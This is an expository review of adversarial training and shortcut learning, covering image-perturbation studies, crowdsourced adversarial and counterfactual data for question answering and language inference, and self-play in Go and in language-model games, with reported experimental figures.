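The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in a July 2026 comparison correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered test pictures, but only 75.28% when an attack can change each colour value by up to 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took these figures from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every model with the same four attacks. The models compared date from 2018 to 2024.

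Bunzel mainly studies how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 99.5%, but much of its lead over the robust models could come from its better architecture. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 perturbation limit. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was 17.5 points, or 14.0 counting only exact architecture matches. The ordinary scores came from other published work, so differences in training recipes may account for some of the gap.

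If non-robust features are real, they help classify new pictures from the same source, so some loss of accuracy there is expected when a network stops using them. Accuracy on that source can't show whether the lost features were shortcuts that would have failed elsewhere or useful details that happened to fall within the perturbation limit.

### More weight on the background

If adversarial training removes faint shortcuts, one might hope that it would reduce reliance on shortcuts in general. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that it can do the opposite. They first analysed a linear model that predicts a number from two groups of inputs. The core features determine the answer, and the shortcuts are merely correlated with the core features. For a model with weights *θ* and an attack of size *ε*, the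 expected squared error under the worst attack is

*c*₂*σ*² + (*c*₁*σ* + *ε*‖*θ*‖)²

where *σ*² is the expected squared error without an attack, *c*₁ is about 0.80 and *c*₂ about 0.36. The term ‖*θ*‖ measures the size of the weights, and the kind of limit determines how to measure it. For an ℓ1 limit it is the largest weight, for an ℓ2 limit the square root of the sum of squared weights, and for an ℓ∞ limit the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs.

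Suppose there is one core feature and one shortcut, and both always equal the answer. Any weights that add up to 1 then predict perfectly, so *σ* takes its smallest value for all of them and only the size of the weights matters. The last row of the table shows the case where the shortcut has three times the scale, so a weight of one third on it is enough.

| Weight on core feature, weight on shortcut | Size under an ℓ1 limit | Size under an ℓ2 limit | Size under an ℓ∞ limit |
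|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0, 1/3 (shortcut on a larger scale) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits, splitting weight between the two features makes the model more robust, because the attack has to divide its budget between them. Splitting doesn't help under an ℓ∞ limit, since the attack can change every feature by the full amount. But if the shortcut has a larger scale, the same attack disturbs it proportionally less, and relying on it alone gives the smallest total disturbance. When the correlation is imperfect, using the shortcut also raises *σ*, but the model will still use it if *ε* is large enough.

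A background fits this description well because it covers much of the picture and small changes to the pixels hardly affect it. However, the analysis is limited. It treats core features and shortcuts as separate inputs, and it covers the training objective but not how a network learns from a limited number of examples.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty networks that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet. The networks covered two architectures, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits, and five attack sizes for each limit. One test replaced the background of every picture with one from another picture, either of the same class or chosen at random. The difference in accuracy between the two measures how much a network depends on the background. It was larger than after ordinary training for nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. With the strongest ℓ2 training, one network lost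 18.9% of its accuracy when backgrounds were random, compared with 9.7% for the ordinarily trained version.

That network was also much less accurate on normal ImageNet pictures, at 56.1% compared with 75.8% for the ordinary version, so general weakness might explain some of the result. To check, Moayeri and colleagues compared the accuracy of networks on two other test sets. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar faults to whole pictures, degrading both an object and its usual background. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual places, positions and viewpoints. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was roughly proportional to accuracy on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet the adversarially trained networks did worse than their ImageNet accuracy would predict. This suggests that they did worse because the objects were out of their usual settings, although an unusual viewpoint also changes how the object itself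 looks.

On Waterbirds, all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when the bird and background did not match. The researchers trained only a new final layer on Waterbirds, without adversarial perturbations, using features the networks had learned from ImageNet. The result therefore concerns features learned through adversarial training on ImageNet, and does not show what adversarial training on Waterbirds would do.

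Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures by raising one colour channel by 0.25, about 64 brightness steps. They made most pictures in five of the classes redder and most in the other five greener, then trained networks on them in the ordinary way. As long as the test pictures had the same tints, networks were more accurate under attack when the tint predicted the class more reliably. A network can therefore appear more robust because it has a large shortcut to rely on, which makes robustness scores harder to interpret.

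### When the effect reverses

The ℓ∞ results were mixed. In some additional tests, Moayeri and colleagues found that classifiers relied less on shortcuts after ℓ∞ training than after ordinary training, which their theory did not explain. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers an account of when this happens.

The researchers assume one feature that always agrees with the label and a shortcut that agrees with it in a fraction *ζ* of the training examples. Each feature forms two clusters, one around +*μ* and one around −*μ*. A feature is more separable when its clusters are further apart relative to their spread. The researchers train a linear classifier on the clean data, use it to perturb every example once, then train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They test the second classifier on unaltered examples in which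 the shortcut is right only half the time. Perturbing once is easier to analyse than perturbing at every step.

With an ℓ∞ limit and moderate bias (a shortcut correlated with the label but not dominant), the second classifier was more accurate than the first over a broad range of separabilities. Under severe bias, the gain remained only if the intended feature was more separable than the shortcut. If the shortcut was more separable, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations reduced accuracy. Simplicity bias helps explain this, since the classifier tends to rely on whichever feature is easier to learn. Simulations showed the same pattern, including when the researchers perturbed the data at every training step.

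These results qualify Moayeri and colleagues' conclusion without overturning it. The calculations used linear models and synthetic data, and the attack moved each feature by 0.01, at most 2% of the clusters' distance from the midpoint, which ranged from 0.5 to 3. Wang and colleagues point out that separability is hard to measure in real photographs, so developers cannot easily tell in advance which case applies. The evidence that ℓ2 training increases reliance on backgrounds is stronger, because it comes from theory and from nearly every network tested. For ℓ∞ training, whether that reliance rises or falls seems to depend on the data.

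### Too few pictures

Researchers usually accept some loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures in return for better accuracy under attack, but adversarial training with a small training set may not bring that improvement. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) studied what they call directed attacks, which concentrate on the object the classifier should recognise. Examples include a shadow over a bird, motion blur, or a small black square covering part of an object. A person can see the change but would still give the same label.

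Their theoretical example has one informative input, equal to +*r*/2 for one class and −*r*/2 for the other, and many inputs of random noise. An attack may move the informative input towards the midpoint by up to *ε*, which is less than *r*/2, so its sign always indicates the correct class. Adversarial training is then equivalent to ordinary training on examples whose informative input has shrunk in magnitude to *r*/2 − *ε*. If there are fewer training examples than inputs, the noise also separates the examples by chance, and the classifier uses it to make up for the weakened signal.

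The ratio of the weight on the informative input to the weight on the noise is proportional to *r* − 2*ε*. With *r* = 12 and *ε* = 4.5, *r* − 2*ε* falls from 12 to 3, so the ratio is a quarter of what ordinary training would give. The classifier becomes less sensitive to the attack, but it makes so many more mistakes on unaltered inputs that its total error under attack rises. Clarysse and colleagues prove that, in this setting, error under attack increases steadily with the size of the attack used in training.

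Adversarial training can also increase image classifiers' error under attack when there are few training pictures. On a version of Waterbirds where the attack could darken or brighten the bird, it increased this error with fewer than about 200 training pictures and reduced it with more. With motion blur, it did harm at 20 pictures but helped at 50. On CIFAR-10, where the attack placed a black square of 2 × 2 pixels on the picture, adversarial training also did harm with small samples and helped with large ones. Searching more thoroughly for the worst position of the square made the small-sample results worse, because the square covered the informative part of the picture more efficiently.

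Here every label was correct and the attack in training matched the one in the test. Training went wrong because the search weakened the intended feature and there were too few examples to show that the alternative features were useless. These results do not carry over directly to most work on adversarial training, which uses changes too small to see.

### Changing colour and style

Perturbations that can change each pixel only slightly cannot alter a large shortcut, such as an object's colour. An image generator can, if it allows separate control over what an object is and how it looks. *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) uses StyleGAN, a network that produces an image from lists of numbers. The numbers for coarse detail control features such as the pose of a face, and those for fine detail mainly control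 its colours.

The AdvMix method first finds the numbers that make StyleGAN reproduce a training picture. It keeps the coarse numbers and searches over the fine ones for a version that the classifier gets wrong. The search uses gradient ascent, as searches over pixels do, but starts from five random styles and stays close to styles that StyleGAN would normally produce. The classifier then trains on the new picture with its original label. For comparison, the researchers also tried RandMix, which picks the fine numbers at random.

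They tested AdvMix and RandMix on handwritten digits with added colours. In one experiment, each digit always had its own colour in training, so colour alone identified it, but the test digits had random colours. The generator had also been trained mostly on zeros, so the colours of other digits were rare in its output. AdvMix still reached 98.79% accuracy and RandMix 97.63%. Reweighting the training pictures could not have separated shape from colour, because no digit ever appeared in another digit's colour. The generator produced such examples by putting the colour of one digit on the shape of another. The shapes and colours came from the training data, and the designers supplied the knowledge that colour does not affect the answer.

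The random method did nearly as well there because each colour was a mixture of red, green and blue, so a network could learn about rare colours from common ones. In a harder version, which used a linear classifier and only pure red, green and blue digits, the share of red digits in the generator's training data made a large difference.

| Generator's training data | Accuracy with random styles | Accuracy with adversarial styles |
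|---|---|---|
| Colours balanced | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

This resembles the maze results, where random sampling failed once distinguishing levels became rare, but a search could still find them. Searching adds little when the useful variations are common. Adversarial training did slightly worse with balanced colours, which Gowal and colleagues suggest may be due to its instability.

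In recognising smiles in celebrity portraits, ordinary training reached 90.22% accuracy, random styles 90.36% and AdvMix's adversarial styles 92.29%, about a fifth fewer errors than ordinary training. Pixel-level training reached 91.11% with a limit of 4/255 and 89.29% with 8/255. AdvMix also did best on the three other facial attributes tested, whereas pixel-level training lowered accuracy on all three. These scores are for ordinary test pictures, so searching for failures need not reduce accuracy if the changes resemble variations in real photographs. It is unclear from the experiment which shortcuts, if any, the classifier had stopped using.

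AdvMix depends on knowing which of the generator's numbers can change without changing the label, and Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely certain. Fine styles are reasonable to vary when classifying smiles because a change of colouring does not turn a smile into a frown. If the task were to recognise blond hair, the same search could turn the hair brown but keep the label "blond", and the classifier would learn to ignore hair colour.

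## Trials in which people write examples to fool a model

People who write new examples don't need a list of features that are safe to vary, as AdvMix does. They can change anything in a text and still give the right answer, so they both generate the adversarial examples and label them. Researchers call this adversarial data collection. Nie and colleagues, among others, found that models trained on these examples do better on further examples of the same kind. It is harder to establish whether such models also do better on ordinary text, because that requires a comparison group who write about the same passages with no model to fool.

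### A randomised trial in question answering

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran such a comparison with 984 crowdworkers, of whom 741 wrote questions. Each writer read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about them and highlighted the answers in the text. The researchers randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a later, similar model), and the third saw no model. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages and received the same basic pay. Writers in the adversarial groups also earned a bonus for each question the model got wrong, and could double their pay by fooling it with all five.

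The design also separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. The researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, all on the same passages. The first contained the questions that had fooled BERT. For each passage, the second contained the same number of randomly chosen questions from the adversarial writers, and the third contained the same number from the ordinary writers. The researchers did the same for ELECTRA, then trained several models on each set.

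Adversarial data helped RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, on three older collections of adversarial questions. The researchers trained it on 23,100 existing questions plus either the new questions that had fooled a model or the ordinary ones. With the questions that had fooled a model, its answers exactly matched the reference more often than with the ordinary ones, by 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 percentage points on the three collections. ELECTRA did not benefit from questions written to fool it.

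The pattern changed on 12 question sets from other sources, including news, textbooks and biomedical research. The table shows RoBERTa's percentage of exact matches after training on the BERT group's data alone.

| Test set | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same writers | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| DuoRC | 31.4 | 36.7 | 41.1 |
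| HotpotQA | 46.5 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| Natural Questions | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| RACE | 28.2 | 31.6 | 29.5 |
| Relation Extraction | 67.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 |
| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| TextbookQA | 25.4 | 29.8 | 35.6 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| Average | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

Training on only the questions that fooled the model gave lower scores than training on ordinary questions on every test set except DROP, which was also collected adversarially. Training on a random sample of the same writers' questions came within 1.3 points of ordinary questions on average, so most of the drop came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. BERT scored lower overall but in the same order, averaging 23.4 with the questions that fooled the model, 30.2 with the random sample and 33.2 with ordinary questions.

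The kinds of questions the writers asked help to explain this. Among 1,130 questions held out from each set, 368 began with "who" or "when" in the ordinary set, 285 in the random adversarial set and 209 in the successful adversarial set. BERT was probably good at names and dates, so writers who wanted the bonus learned to avoid them. They also asked more questions that required reasoning about numbers, which may be why DROP, where such reasoning matters, was the exception. The search for failures had created its own distribution shift, towards questions that were hard for BERT and away from those most readers ask.

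Mixing in other data reduced the harm but did not remove it. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the 12 sets after training on the 23,100 existing questions alone. Adding the successful questions lowered this average to 42.2, while adding random adversarial questions raised it to 47.0 and adding ordinary ones raised it to 47.7.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* reports a more favourable result from a 20-round comparison of ordinary, static and dynamic data. Each writer could join only one of the three groups, and the groups ran in parallel at the same time of day, but the paper does not describe assigning writers to groups at random.

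Every group wrote statements about the same ten paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, and the model had to decide whether each statement definitely followed from its paragraph. Each group produced 550 statements a round for 20 rounds. At least three other workers labelled each statement without seeing the writer's label, and around 7,000 per group passed this check. For the final test, three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote about 1,000 more statements on the same ten paragraphs, without a model to fool.

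For the first four rounds, ordinary statements gave the best accuracy. Their benefit then levelled off, while the adversarial groups' data continued to help. After 20 rounds, the model trained on dynamic data scored 84.4% on the test, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies a score of about 79% for that model. The model trained on data written against the frozen model scored between the two, and all these differences were statistically significant. A dynamic example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but buying more ordinary data would not have closed the gap, because it had stopped adding much by then.

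The trial also measured shortcuts by using a classifier that sees only the statement and not the paragraph. The statement alone should give it no useful information, but it reached 75.4% accuracy on the ordinary data, compared with 69.3% on the static data and 69.7% on the dynamic data. Part of this difference arises because the more common label made up 58.5% of the ordinary statements and 54.6% of the dynamic ones. Trying to fool a model therefore weakened this shortcut only slightly.

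### Why the trials disagree

The trials disagree partly because their tests differed. The 20-round trial's main test used the same paragraphs the model had trained on. On two standard collections with other texts, training on any of the three groups' data left the model's accuracy about the same as before. One of these collections, HANS, is designed to catch models that assume a statement follows from a passage if nearly all its words appear there. So neither trial found that adversarial data improves performance on unfamiliar, non-adversarial text.

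They still differ on whether it does harm there. The model in the 20-round trial had already trained on three large collections for the same task, and a few thousand extra statements were unlikely to outweigh that training. In the question-answering trial, the harm was likewise smaller when the researchers mixed in existing questions.

The benefit on familiar passages may come from how thoroughly the writers covered them. The 20-round trial ended with about 700 training statements per paragraph, compared with about three questions per passage in the question-answering trial. Someone writing the hundredth ordinary statement about a paragraph is likely to repeat earlier ones, but having to fool a model gives a writer a reason to find something new. The dynamic statements did use more distinct words and resemble each other less than the ordinary ones.

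The researchers also trained ALBERT, a newer model than the one the writers had faced, on each group's final data. It got 83.1% right with ordinary data, 84.6% with static data and 85.8% with dynamic data. More than half of the gain therefore came from giving writers a model to fool, and the rest came from updating that model.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, work out what repeated rounds can guarantee. In their model, each round trains a classifier to an error of at most *ε* on the current mixture of data, finds the inputs it gets wrong, and adds them to the mixture in equal proportion. Suppose *ε* is 1%. Half of the second classifier's training data consists of the first one's errors, so it can repeat at most 2% of them, and the two are wrong together on at most 0.02% of inputs. With a third classifier, a majority vote among the three is wrong on at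 most 0.11%. After that, progress can stall, because each old set of errors makes up a shrinking share of the mixture and a new classifier can get more of it wrong while staying within *ε*. This is a worst case, and accuracy in the 20-round trial kept rising well past the third round.

The choice of task cannot be the whole explanation either, because another randomised trial in question answering favoured adversarial data. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) collected 2,000 questions under each of 20 conditions. In two of these, people wrote without other help, producing ordinary questions in one and adversarial questions in the other. The researchers trained ELECTRA on each set and tested it on MRQA, the collection that supplied the 12 test sets above. Its F1 score, which gives credit for partial overlap with the reference answer, was 58.8 with adversarial questions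 and 52.0 with ordinary ones.

These writers faced a model that had already been trained on adversarial questions, and only 1.86% of their questions fooled it. Nearly all of the adversarial training set therefore consisted of failed attempts, so it resembles the random sample in Kaushik and colleagues' trial much more than it resembles the successful questions. This supports Kaushik and colleagues' suggestion that trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding. But training on their random sample gave slightly worse results than training on ordinary questions, including with ELECTRA.

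Bartolo and colleagues point to their small datasets as a possible explanation, since earlier work had found adversarial data most useful when data is scarce. But in the 20-round trial, ordinary data was ahead at the start, so dataset size may not be the full explanation. Bartolo and colleagues also used longer passages, which came from only 421 Wikipedia pages.

Wrong labels could also be part of the explanation. If a writer highlights the wrong answer and the model gives the right one, the question is counted as successfully fooling the model. Suppose writers make this mistake on 5% of questions, and the model truly fails on 20% of the rest. About 21% of the "successful" questions then have wrong answers. If the model improves until it truly fails on only 2%, that share rises to 72%. Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which dynamic data collection with noisy labels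 comes to concentrate on mislabelled inputs. In the question-answering trial that found harm, other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers threw out all the work of writers who failed too many checks. In the two trials that found a benefit, other workers checked every example. This explanation fits the poor results of the successful questions, but it remains a conjecture because no trial has varied only the amount of checking.

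Together, the trials give little evidence that more rounds alone would have reversed the negative result. Keeping the failed attempts, checking every label and collecting many examples per passage all seem at least as important.

### The smallest edit that changes the answer

A writer who tries to fool a model may not produce a distinguishing example, but researchers can instead ask for one directly. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked workers to edit a movie review to express the opposite opinion, changing only what was necessary. One worker changed "fascinating" to "expected" in a description of a thriller. Another changed a rating from 3 stars to 8, along with the accompanying adjective. The original and edited texts together are called counterfactually augmented data.

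In the original reviews, the word "horror" was associated with negative opinions and "romantic" with positive ones, and simple classifiers relied on both. Suppose 100 reviews contain "horror" and 80 of them are negative. Editors who reverse each review's opinion have no reason to change the word, since a horror film can be good or bad. With the edited copies added, 100 negative and 100 positive reviews contain "horror", so it no longer predicts the opinion. The editors need to know what makes a review positive or negative, but they don't need to have noticed that "horror" was a shortcut. They also work without seeing a model, so they are building distinguishing examples into a fixed dataset, not searching for a model's failures.

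The researchers trained classifiers on about 1,700 original reviews, on edited versions of those reviews, and on both sets combined. The table shows the percentage accuracy of BERT and of a linear classifier that uses only word counts.

| Training reviews | Linear, original test | Linear, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
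| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of them edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The linear classifier trained only on original reviews did no better than chance on the edited ones. Training it on eleven times as many originals raised its accuracy to only 60.9%, while adding 1,700 edited reviews instead raised it to 87.3%. Training on edited reviews alone did not solve the problem, because they contain the same correlations in reverse. BERT had much less to gain, perhaps because some of the correlations did not hold in the text it was pretrained on.

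The edited test favours a model that has trained on edits, so results on other kinds of text are better evidence. The researchers tested five types of classifier on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, training on the half-edited set gave higher accuracy than training on the same number of original reviews. BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points. But it lost 1.7 points on original movie reviews, much as one would expect if the genre words had been useful there.

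*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) uses linear regression to offer an explanation of why a classifier would use a shortcut such as "horror" when the review also contains an intended feature such as "awful". In its model, the intended feature determines the label, and the shortcut has no effect on the label but shares a common cause with the intended feature. If the intended feature is measured exactly, the regression gives the shortcut no weight. If the measurement is noisy, the shortcut becomes a useful second clue to the feature's true value. With all the effects and variances in the paper's equations set to 1, the weights on the intended feature and the shortcut are 1 and 0 with exact measurement, 0.6 and 0.2 with a noise variance of 1, and 0.13 and 0.43 with a noise variance of 10.

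They argue that a network trained on limited data detects meaning imperfectly, which has much the same effect as noise. Editing pairs each value of the shortcut with both a positive and a negative version of the intended feature, so the shortcut no longer helps predict the label, however noisy the measurement is.

They tested this account by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. Replacing the words that people had identified as deciding the sentiment lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by about 11% on movie reviews and by 28.7% on Yelp reviews. Replacing the other words lowered accuracy by about 10% on movie reviews but raised it by 1.5% on Yelp, which suggests that those words had helped the classifier only on movie reviews.

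### When the edits are too much alike

The method did less well on natural language inference, the task of judging whether a statement follows from a passage. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* that models trained on the edited examples generalised no better than models trained on a similar amount of unedited data, and did worse on some tests designed to be difficult.

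Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace this to the narrowness of the edits. For example, if a passage describes a woman whose two children are eating pizza, an editor can make the statement "The two children near the lady are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears with both labels, as "horror" did in the reviews, so training discourages the model from using it. But the number of children matters too, and the model may then accept a statement about three children. Training on edited pairs discourages the use of any feature the editors leave alone, whether or not it is a shortcut.

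Joshi and He quantify this in a linear model where the intended features and the shortcut are equally strong overall. If the intended features that editors change account for less than about 77% of the intended features' total strength (measured by squared averages), the trained model ends up further from the ideal predictor than it would with no edits.

The researchers sorted edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, always with 1,400 examples. The model trained on edits that insert words got 79.3% right on new insertions, but only 67.8% on edits that replace words and 55.0% on edits that add or remove a negation. A model trained on ordinary examples got 75.2% on replacements and 69.3% on negations. The method worked better for yes-or-no questions about a passage, where training on word replacements improved accuracy on every type of edit tested. When the researchers included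 more types of edit without adding examples, accuracy on texts from other sources rose.

In the inference task, models trained on edited data did better than models trained on ordinary data on texts from other sources only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. As the datasets grew, ordinary examples covered more of the intended features, but the edits, which were of the same few types, did not. Starting from a stronger model also removed the advantage. BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, a negligible difference, whereas RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data.

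Edits made to break one shortcut also strengthened some others. Editors often inserted "not" because it is an easy way to contradict a passage, and this habit made negation words a better predictor of contradiction than they had been in the original data. On two sets of examples that contain a negation but no contradiction, models trained on the edited data had accuracies of 49.6% and 55.7%, compared with 57.5% and 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data. Statements that had more than 90% of their words in the passage also became more likely to be labelled "follows", which is the shortcut that HANS tests for.

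### Writers with a model to help them

If habit is the problem, a model might help by suggesting examples writers would not think of. In the other 18 conditions of their trial, Bartolo and colleagues gave writers an assistant based on BART, a text-generating model. A writer highlighted an answer in the passage, and the assistant proposed a question, which the writer could accept, edit or reject. The assistant offered its most probable questions, those on which the question-answering model had the lowest confidence, or those that model was most likely to get wrong. In some conditions the assistant also suggested the answers.

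Assistance made fooling the model much faster. Without it, adversarial writers spent a median of 4,863 seconds (81 minutes) for each question that fooled the model and passed the checks. In the best assisted condition, they needed 668 seconds (about 11 minutes). The success rate rose from 1.86% to as much as 9.53%, and the quickest assisted writers took 37% less time per question.

The questions did not become correspondingly more useful for training, so how often examples fool a model is a poor measure of what another model will learn from them. On one of the older adversarial collections, the F1 score rose from 34.2 to 40.3 in the best case, and on another from 26.9 to 30.7. But on MRQA, none of the 18 assisted conditions matched the 58.8 achieved with questions from unaided adversarial writers. The clearest example is a group who had no model to beat but received suggestions likely to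 fool one. They wrote more than twice as many questions that fooled the model as the unaided adversarial writers did, but their data scored 54.3.

An assistant can also drop the rule of changing as little as possible. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2, an early language model, rewrite sentences from movie reviews to express the opposite opinion. They used versions trained only on positive or only on negative text to supply the opinion, and forced them to keep words for the original's subject matter, such as "movie" and "plot devices". On most tests with text from other sources, a sentiment classifier did better when trained on these loose rewrites than on people's minimal edits. Training on the human edits worked better for tests that people had also made by editing. Looser rewriting avoids some of the sameness that Joshi and He describe, but it separates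 features less cleanly, since the shortcut may change along with the opinion.

Recent systems often have no human writer. In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a large teacher model examines a picture and a running catalogue of a smaller model's mistakes, then writes new questions aimed at those weaknesses. The teacher also supplies the expected answers, grades the smaller model's replies and updates the catalogue. *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs* (2026) describes a similar search for a model's weaknesses in specialised fields, and reports substantial gains in reasoning for small language models even with little data. Such loops can run for far more rounds than any budget for crowdworkers would allow. However, when the teacher writes, answers and grades its own questions, the labels no longer get the independent check that the trials with a positive result had in common.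 *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports no drop on four unrelated benchmarks after adversarial training of a small language model, though from a single run, which suggests that the loss of accuracy elsewhere that Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues found is not inevitable.

The main randomised evidence with human writers still comes from BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, models from 2018 to 2020 that are tiny by present standards, and the results may not carry over to current language models. A model that has read far more text has met more examples in which common shortcuts fail, so a few thousand new ones may improve it less, as happened when Joshi and He replaced BERT with RoBERTa. It is also harder to fool. *Dynabench* (2021), which introduced the web platform that all three trials adapted, noted that writers needed more time for each valid example as the models improved. If writers' mistakes do not become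 rarer as quickly as real failures do, a growing share of apparent failures will be examples that the writers labelled wrongly.

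## Self-play compared with training on recorded examples

### Human games and self-play in Go

The rules of a game decide who won, so self-play can produce any number of new examples without relying on human writers, who sometimes label examples wrongly. The best-known comparison with recorded examples involves AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017.

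Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned from thousands of human games. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and trained only on games against itself. Its neural network takes a position as input and estimates which moves are promising and who will win. A search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then brings the network's estimates closer to the moves the search chose and to the actual result of the game. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

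The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in recorded human games. This network predicted human experts' moves better than the self-taught player did. But the self-taught player was much stronger overall and beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training, according to the researchers, quoted in Axios's *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). Ranking the two by how accurately they predicted human moves would therefore have put the weaker player first, because reproducing people's mistakes raises the score.

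DeepMind (2017) also reported that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated a human champion. That version had a different design and different training data, so the match is weaker evidence about self-play. Even the closer comparison changed two things at once, because the self-taught network trained on different positions and on moves that a search had chosen.

### What an opponent supplies

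Recorded games contain the positions that experts reach. A learner that imitates the experts will sometimes choose a different move, which may lead to positions that no record contains. If the learner departs from the records on 1% of its moves, it has only a 37% chance of following them for 100 moves in a row. In self-play, the learner's own moves create the training positions, so it practises in the situations its mistakes lead to.

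The opponent also improves along with the learner, which keeps the chance of winning near one half, where the Elo calculation showed there is most to learn. The rules determine who wins, so the result is correct even for positions nobody has seen before. But they don't specify which moves led to the result, so the learner has to work that out over many games.

Self-play may still fail to produce distinguishing examples. If both copies of the program misjudge the same kind of position, neither will exploit the other's error. Strong Go programs have had weaknesses of this kind.

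### Language models that play games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether self-play in simple games could improve a language model's general reasoning. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny poker game with three cards) and a negotiation game in which the players trade resources. One model plays both sides, and an instruction tells it which side it is on. At each turn it writes out its reasoning and then its move. At the end of the game, the winner receives +1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw.

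Training makes the text a player wrote more probable if the result was better than expected, and less probable if it was worse. What to expect depends on the role, since the first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate running average, or baseline *b*, for each role in each game. After a game with result *R*, it calculates

*b* ← 0.95 × *b* + 0.05 × *R*

*A* = *R* − *b*

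where *A* sets the direction and size of the adjustment. If the first player's baseline is 0.4, a win counts for about 0.6 and a loss for about −1.4. For a second player with a baseline of −0.4, a win counts for about 1.4. A single baseline for both roles would stay near zero, and the model would get credit just for having moved first. When Liu and colleagues removed the role baselines, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy on maths problems crashed from 35% to 12% at around the 150th training step.

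The recorded examples came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which played the same games against itself. The smaller models were trained to reproduce 25,000 winning records from these games. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. Neither kind of training used problems from these benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
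|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play did better for every model, but the gains were small for the last two, which had already been trained further to follow instructions or to reason. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, which was most of the gain from training on all three games. To find out what carried over, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in games and in maths solutions. Late in training, the model worked through a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions. These results are consistent with habits carrying over from the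 games, but they do not establish that those habits caused the higher scores.

The 4.8-point gap between imitation and self-play for Qwen3-4B-Base cannot be attributed to the choice of examples alone, because the training methods also differed. Imitation makes every word of a recorded text more probable, including the parts that did not help win the game. Self-play uses reinforcement learning on text the model wrote, and the model learns from losses as well as wins.

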